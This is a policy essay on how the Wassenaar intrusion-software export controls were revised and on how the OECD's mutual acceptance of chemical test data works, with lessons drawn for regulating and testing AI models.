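The first attempt mostly failed. Abdollah (2016), in *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools*, reported that the December 2016 meeting agreed only to focus some of the language on software that attackers use to control malware. Members of Congress from both parties urged the incoming Trump administration to keep trying, and in December 2017 Wassenaar members agreed on three main changes:

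- The controls on hardware and software now cover products designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything designed to operate or communicate with it.
- The controls on technology exempt vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to people who can get it repaired, and the exchange of information needed to respond to a cyber incident.
- The software control exempts products that only provide basic updates and upgrades.

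The exemption for disclosure and incident response largely resolved the conflict, because it depends on the purpose of an exchange. Under the new text, the Polish researcher could send VMware technical details of a flaw without a licence, while a company selling the same knowledge for use in spyware would still need one. An exporter could lie about the purpose, so the members added a note confirming that authorities may check.

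The United States got less than it had asked for, because the control on technology remained in place. Moussouris called the result a victory "not of perfection, but of progress".

### The American licence exception

Commerce finally published a rule in October 2021. It put the revised controls into American law and created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception has three kinds of limit:

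- Destination: it doesn't cover a few countries under the strictest US restrictions.
- Recipient: it excludes most government users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. It also excludes many private users in some of those countries, but not when the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
- Use: an exporter can't rely on it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system without the owner's permission.

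The exemption in the Wassenaar text applies separately, regardless of the recipient. An American researcher can therefore explain a flaw to a foreign government agency responsible for fixing it, but may need a licence to send that agency a controlled program.

DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), a law firm's analysis, argues that ACE depends so heavily on the facts of each case that it helps with only a narrow set of exports. A small security company would have to classify its product, the country, the customer and the intended use before using the exception. The rule is still much less restrictive than the 2015 proposal, which had no exception for security research. It also puts more weight on who gets a tool and what they do with it, as some critics at the 2016 hearing had wanted.

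### Where eight years went

| Stage | Dates | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the first American proposal | December 2013 to May 2015 | 17 |
| Taking comments and deciding to renegotiate | May 2015 to March 2016 | 10 |
| Renegotiating the list | March 2016 to December 2017 | 21 |
| Writing a new American rule | December 2017 to October 2021 | 46 |
| Waiting for the rule to take effect | October 2021 to March 2022 | 5 |

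The correction to the list came four years after the original mistake, and the American rule came almost eight years after it. The need for consensus explains only part of the delay. Getting 41 countries to agree took 21 months, and Commerce then took more than twice as long to write its own rule.

The delay did little harm to researchers dealing only with American colleagues, because the United States had no intrusion software control in force. But it left American surveillance products without such a control for eight years, although older encryption rules covered some of them. Many other countries had the opposite problem because they had put the flawed wording into law. Symantec told Congress that it was holding back a product in one country while its lawyers worked out what to do.

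AI rules would not be effective if they took four years to correct, as the list did. At the central estimate for language models, the compute needed for a given capability falls 64-fold in that time. Commerce lifted its June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days, but Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the order had repeated the 2013 mistake of hampering defenders.

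The last stage of the Wassenaar process provides a better timetable. Commerce issued its 2021 rule as an "interim final rule", which set a start date for the controls while the public could still comment. It published a revised version seven months later, in May 2022, according to KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022). An AI regulator could do the same, provided that the first version already exempted obvious defensive uses. Otherwise, the rule would restrict defenders' work while officials reviewed the comments.

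Rules can be corrected this way only when one authority controls the text. Correcting an AI control on the Wassenaar list would require Russia's consent, and the agreement still wouldn't bind China, whose companies release the strongest open models.

### Whether surveillance exports fell

The 2017 changes made the control less harmful to defenders but no better at stopping sales of surveillance tools. Hinck noted continuing revelations that European companies had sold such tools to Middle Eastern dictators. The EU had controlled intrusion software since 2015, but some of those sales may have happened before then. The definition of intrusion software also remained broad enough to cover some legitimate security products.

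Hacking Team, one of the companies the control was meant for, got a licence from the Italian government to continue selling its software. Emails published after the company was hacked showed that it had sold to Ethiopia and Sudan. Goodwin cited this to Congress as an example of the control failing, but didn't say when the sales took place, so some may have come before the licence. Even so, a control can do little if the exporter's own government will approve sales to repressive customers, and the 2017 text left those decisions to each government.

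Buyers could also turn to suppliers outside the group. Israel, which has its own surveillance industry, considered a more precise definition of intrusion software in 2016 but then substantially loosened its licensing rules. Members of Congress worried that repressive governments might go to criminals, who would ignore licensing rules.

Mulholland doubted that export controls could work on software at all. He recalled that when he was in the British military, Russian inspectors came with a list of 36 missile launchers, counted 36 and left satisfied. He then showed the committee about 40 lines of code that could exploit a serious flaw, and that anyone could photocopy or email. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, likewise argues that export controls have historically worked far less well on digital goods than on physical ones.

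This is a strong argument against trying to contain a few lines of code, but a weaker one against licensing commercial spyware. A company like Hacking Team has an office, employees and paying customers, so its government can find out who it sells to and refuse a licence.

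## How countries came to accept each other's chemical safety tests

The Wassenaar countries share a list of goods to control, but each government decides which exports to license. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a similar arrangement for chemicals. Its members have to accept safety tests done in one another's laboratories, but each decides whether a chemical is safe enough to sell.

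The OECD's governing council began the Mutual Acceptance of Data system in 1981. According to the OECD, the council's decision is legally binding on members that didn't abstain. A member must accept test data from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. The council added rules on inspecting laboratories in 1989 and a way for non-members to join in 1997.

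### Checking that a test works

A test guideline is a published procedure for one kind of test, such as whether a chemical irritates the skin. Scientists validate a new test by showing that it is reliable and relevant. Under guidance from the OECD (2005), a test is reliable if laboratories that follow the same protocol keep getting the same results. It is relevant if it measures or predicts the effect that regulators care about, which a reliable test may not do.

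The guidance lists eight principles that experts agreed on at a workshop in Solna, Sweden, in 1996. The developers of a test must explain why regulators need it and how its results relate to harm in a living body. They publish a detailed protocol and show how much results vary within and between laboratories. They try the test on reference chemicals, preferably labelled only with codes so nobody can favour the expected answer, and compare the results with existing toxicity data. Reviewers must be able to see all the data, which should normally come from work done under good laboratory practice.

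Organisers measure the variation between laboratories with a "ring test", in which several laboratories test the same samples. This can expose problems that nobody thought to mention in the protocol. In one case, plastic labware from the same company differed from region to region.

Many older tests never went through this process. Regulators accepted them because they had used them for years, and the OECD acknowledged in 2005 that its guidelines were largely based on such tests.

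### Checking the laboratory and its inspectors

Good laboratory practice is a set of rules about how a laboratory organises and records its work. It began as a response to fraud, according to *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008). In the 1970s American investigators found serious problems at Industrial Bio-Test, one of the largest private testing laboratories. The EPA told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of the laboratory's tests, and the affair cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the first rules in 1978, and in 1983 a court convicted three men from the laboratory of doctoring data.

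A laboratory that follows the rules writes down its procedures in advance, checks the identity and purity of the chemical, and keeps all its raw data for inspectors. The director of each study states in the final report how far the study complied. OECD's *Guidance Document for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* (2019) warns regulators about weaker claims, such as that a study was done "in the spirit of" the rules.

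National monitoring authorities inspect the laboratories, in most countries every two or three years, and audit some of their studies. They share their findings on a password-protected OECD website, so a Japanese regulator can look up a Brazilian laboratory without contacting the inspectors in Brazil.

The inspectors are also reviewed. Evaluators visit each national programme every ten years, according to the OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* (2023). In 2022 they made seven visits, including to the programmes of the US EPA, India and Norway. Ten years is a long time between full reviews, but without them countries would have little reason to accept foreign inspections.

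Other countries have to accept an OECD member's safety test data only if that member has passed an evaluation. OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes* lists Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg as members that haven't passed. They must still accept data from countries that have.

Non-members start on similar terms, as provisional adherents. A country becomes a full adherent, with the same rights and duties as a member, once its inspection programme passes and its government formally commits to the system. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa are full adherents, but China is not. Argentina's status doesn't cover medicines.

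### One study and different decisions

A country that accepts a study doesn't have to agree with its conclusions. The OECD's guidance for regulators doesn't cover interpreting the data or assessing risk.

Regulators can set very different limits from the same experiment, without anyone repeating it. Tyl (2009), who directed a study of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastic bottles and can linings, reported in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* that mice could eat about 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day without harm. Suppose one regulator divides that dose by 100 to allow for differences between mice and people, and a more cautious one divides it by 1,000. For a person weighing 60 kilograms, the first would allow 3 milligrams a day and the second 0.3.

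Official views of bisphenol A differed even within one country. In 2008 the FDA considered it safe at normal levels of exposure, as did Europe's food safety agency. But the US National Toxicology Program expressed "some concern" about its effects on behaviour and the prostate gland. *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies to Assess Human Exposure* points out that the expert panels chose different studies from essentially the same literature.

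The rules later diverged too. In December 2024 the EU adopted a ban on bisphenol A in most materials that touch food, while the United States still allowed it in can linings. The EU had reviewed newer research by then, so the difference didn't come only from reading the same test differently.

Governments would probably never have agreed to accept foreign test data if they had also had to approve foreign products. In return for keeping the power to approve or reject products, they gave up the power to delay one by demanding that its maker repeat a valid test.

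### What the system saves

OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, published in 2019, estimates that the organisation's whole environment, health and safety programme saves about €309 million a year after costs. Nearly all of this comes from not repeating tests, and pesticides account for about two-thirds. Companies introduced 11 new pesticides a year, spent €21.5 million testing each one, and sold them in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. The OECD assumed that without the system, each additional region would reject 35% of the data, so the yearly saving is

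11 × €21.5 million × 35% × 2.5 = €207 million

The 35% figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from a survey of companies, which had to guess what governments would do without the agreement. The OECD considers it conservative, but at 20% the saving on pesticides would fall to €118 million.

The estimate leaves out some benefits, such as savings when regulators re-examine older pesticides. It counts the OECD's own spending and what governments spend on taking part in OECD meetings, but leaves out the cost of national inspections and laboratory record-keeping. Countries would probably have some of those costs anyway. Companies receive almost all the savings, while governments save only about €2 million a year, by sharing pesticide reviews.

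The OECD estimates that its programme also avoids the use of about 32,700 animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone, partly because computer models replace some tests.

### Careful work on the wrong test

Myers and colleagues argued that regulators treated good laboratory practice as proof of good science. The FDA and its European counterpart had relied on a few industry-funded studies of bisphenol A that followed the rules, and given little weight to hundreds of academic studies that didn't. But the rules don't require a sensitive test. One of the favoured studies used a strain of rat that, according to Myers and colleagues, responds to a synthetic oestrogen only at more than 100 times the dose in a contraceptive pill. If so, the strain was a poor choice for testing bisphenol A, which acts like a weak oestrogen.

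Becker, Janus and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments*, replied on behalf of industry associations. They agreed that compliance shouldn't be the only criterion, but thought it deserved extra weight because regulators can audit the raw data, which journal reviewers rarely see. They also said that laboratories around the world had validated most of the required test methods. That is hard to reconcile with the OECD's admission that its guidelines mostly came from older tests without formal validation.

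Tyl, whose own studies were among those criticised, replied that government researchers had detected the effects of oestrogens in the same kind of rat. She added that larger studies had not reproduced the harm that small academic studies reported at low doses. In her view, exploratory research finds possible dangers, and scientists then validate the best new measurements and add them to the guidelines.

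Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, answered that they accepted rules against fraud but objected to treating them as sufficient. They also noted that Tyl's published paper gave the age of her mice as about 14 weeks, while she later testified that they were five or six months old. Good laboratory practice is well suited to settling a question like that, because inspectors can check the records, but it can't settle whether the mice were sensitive enough.

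The criticism therefore applies more strongly to regulators who use good laboratory practice to filter out other research than to the Mutual Acceptance of Data, which also requires an agreed test method. The OECD has since moved some way towards the critics' position with new advice on using academic studies that don't follow the guidelines, described in Karolinska Institutet's *New OECD Guidance Document supports use of research data in regulatory assessments* (2025).

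### Slow to change

An agreed test method is useful only while it remains a good one, and the OECD is slow to adopt replacements. Laboratories finished the ring test of one cell-based method for detecting skin allergens in early 2010, but the OECD didn't adopt the method until 2015. Laboratory work on a test using fish gill cells took less than two years, and adoption took another five.

In these two cases, most of the delay came after the ring tests. Dropping the tests, which some people want to make optional to speed things up, would have saved fairly little time and removed the best evidence that the methods worked in more than one laboratory.

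Even the guidance on validation is out of date. Harrill (2025), in *International harmonization of test method validation*, notes that it was 20 years old and that work on modernising it began in 2023. Newer approaches often combine several cell tests and computer models, which the old guidance wasn't really written for. The revision was still under way in 2026, according to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*.

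### "One substance, one assessment"

The OECD system lets two countries reach different conclusions about a chemical. Within the EU, agencies can also disagree about the same chemical when they assess it under separate laws on, for example, food, pesticides and workplace safety. Companies send data to several agencies in different formats, and officials at one agency may not know what data another holds. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455* (2025) warns that this makes inconsistent assessments more likely and can damage public trust.

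The regulation is part of a package called "one substance, one assessment", along with a second regulation and a directive. All three took effect on 1 January 2026. They set up a common data platform, run by the European Chemicals Agency, and give the EU's agencies clearer roles. The platform doesn't have to be ready until 2 January 2029, according to ChemRadar's *EU to Establish Unified Chemicals Data Platform by 2029* (2025).

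Public authorities will have full access to the platform, including confidential data, while companies and the public will see less. Data on medicines will be added in stages, starting with the ingredients that matter most for other laws or for the environment.

The reform goes further than the OECD's because it aims for consistent assessments as well as shared data. This is reasonable within one legal system, where two agencies have little reason to disagree about whether a chemical damages the liver. They may still need different rules for the chemical in toys and in factories, since a child and a gloved worker face different risks.

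### Which of these conditions AI testing meets

AI testers have some of the same arrangements, but mostly in an early or voluntary form.

| Condition | Chemical tests | AI tests in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable methods | Guidelines last for years | New models can outgrow a test within months |
| Repeatability | Ring tests between laboratories | Some joint tests by national bodies, with results that depend heavily on the setup |
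| Open methods | Public protocol, and data open to reviewers | Some published methods, but many secret questions and a classified US test |
| Inspection of testers | National inspectors, reviewed every ten years | No agreed accreditation for the auditors that companies have promised to hire |
| Duty to accept results | Binding | No agreement on what should follow from a result |

Stability is the hardest condition to meet. Projects to write or revise OECD guidelines typically stay on the work programme for one to three years, according to ICAPO (2026), a coalition of animal protection groups. Several closed models completed the simulated network attack used in the Kimi K3 assessment within months of the first success. A committee working at the OECD's pace would probably have adopted that test too late to tell the best models apart.

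Openness about tests is also harder for AI, because developers can train a model on published questions, while a chemical behaves the same way whether or not its protocol is public. A partial solution is to publish the procedure but keep the particular questions secret, much as ring tests use coded samples. Scale AI does something like this with its private chemistry questions.

Inspection looks more achievable, because an inspector can check whether testers kept honest records even if the test changes every few months. The OECD's inspectors have begun to consider AI, but only as a laboratory tool, such as software that examines tissue samples.

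The chemical system also lacked some of these conditions at the start. The American rules on record-keeping came in 1978 and the duty to accept foreign data in 1981, but experts didn't agree on the principles for validating tests until 1996.
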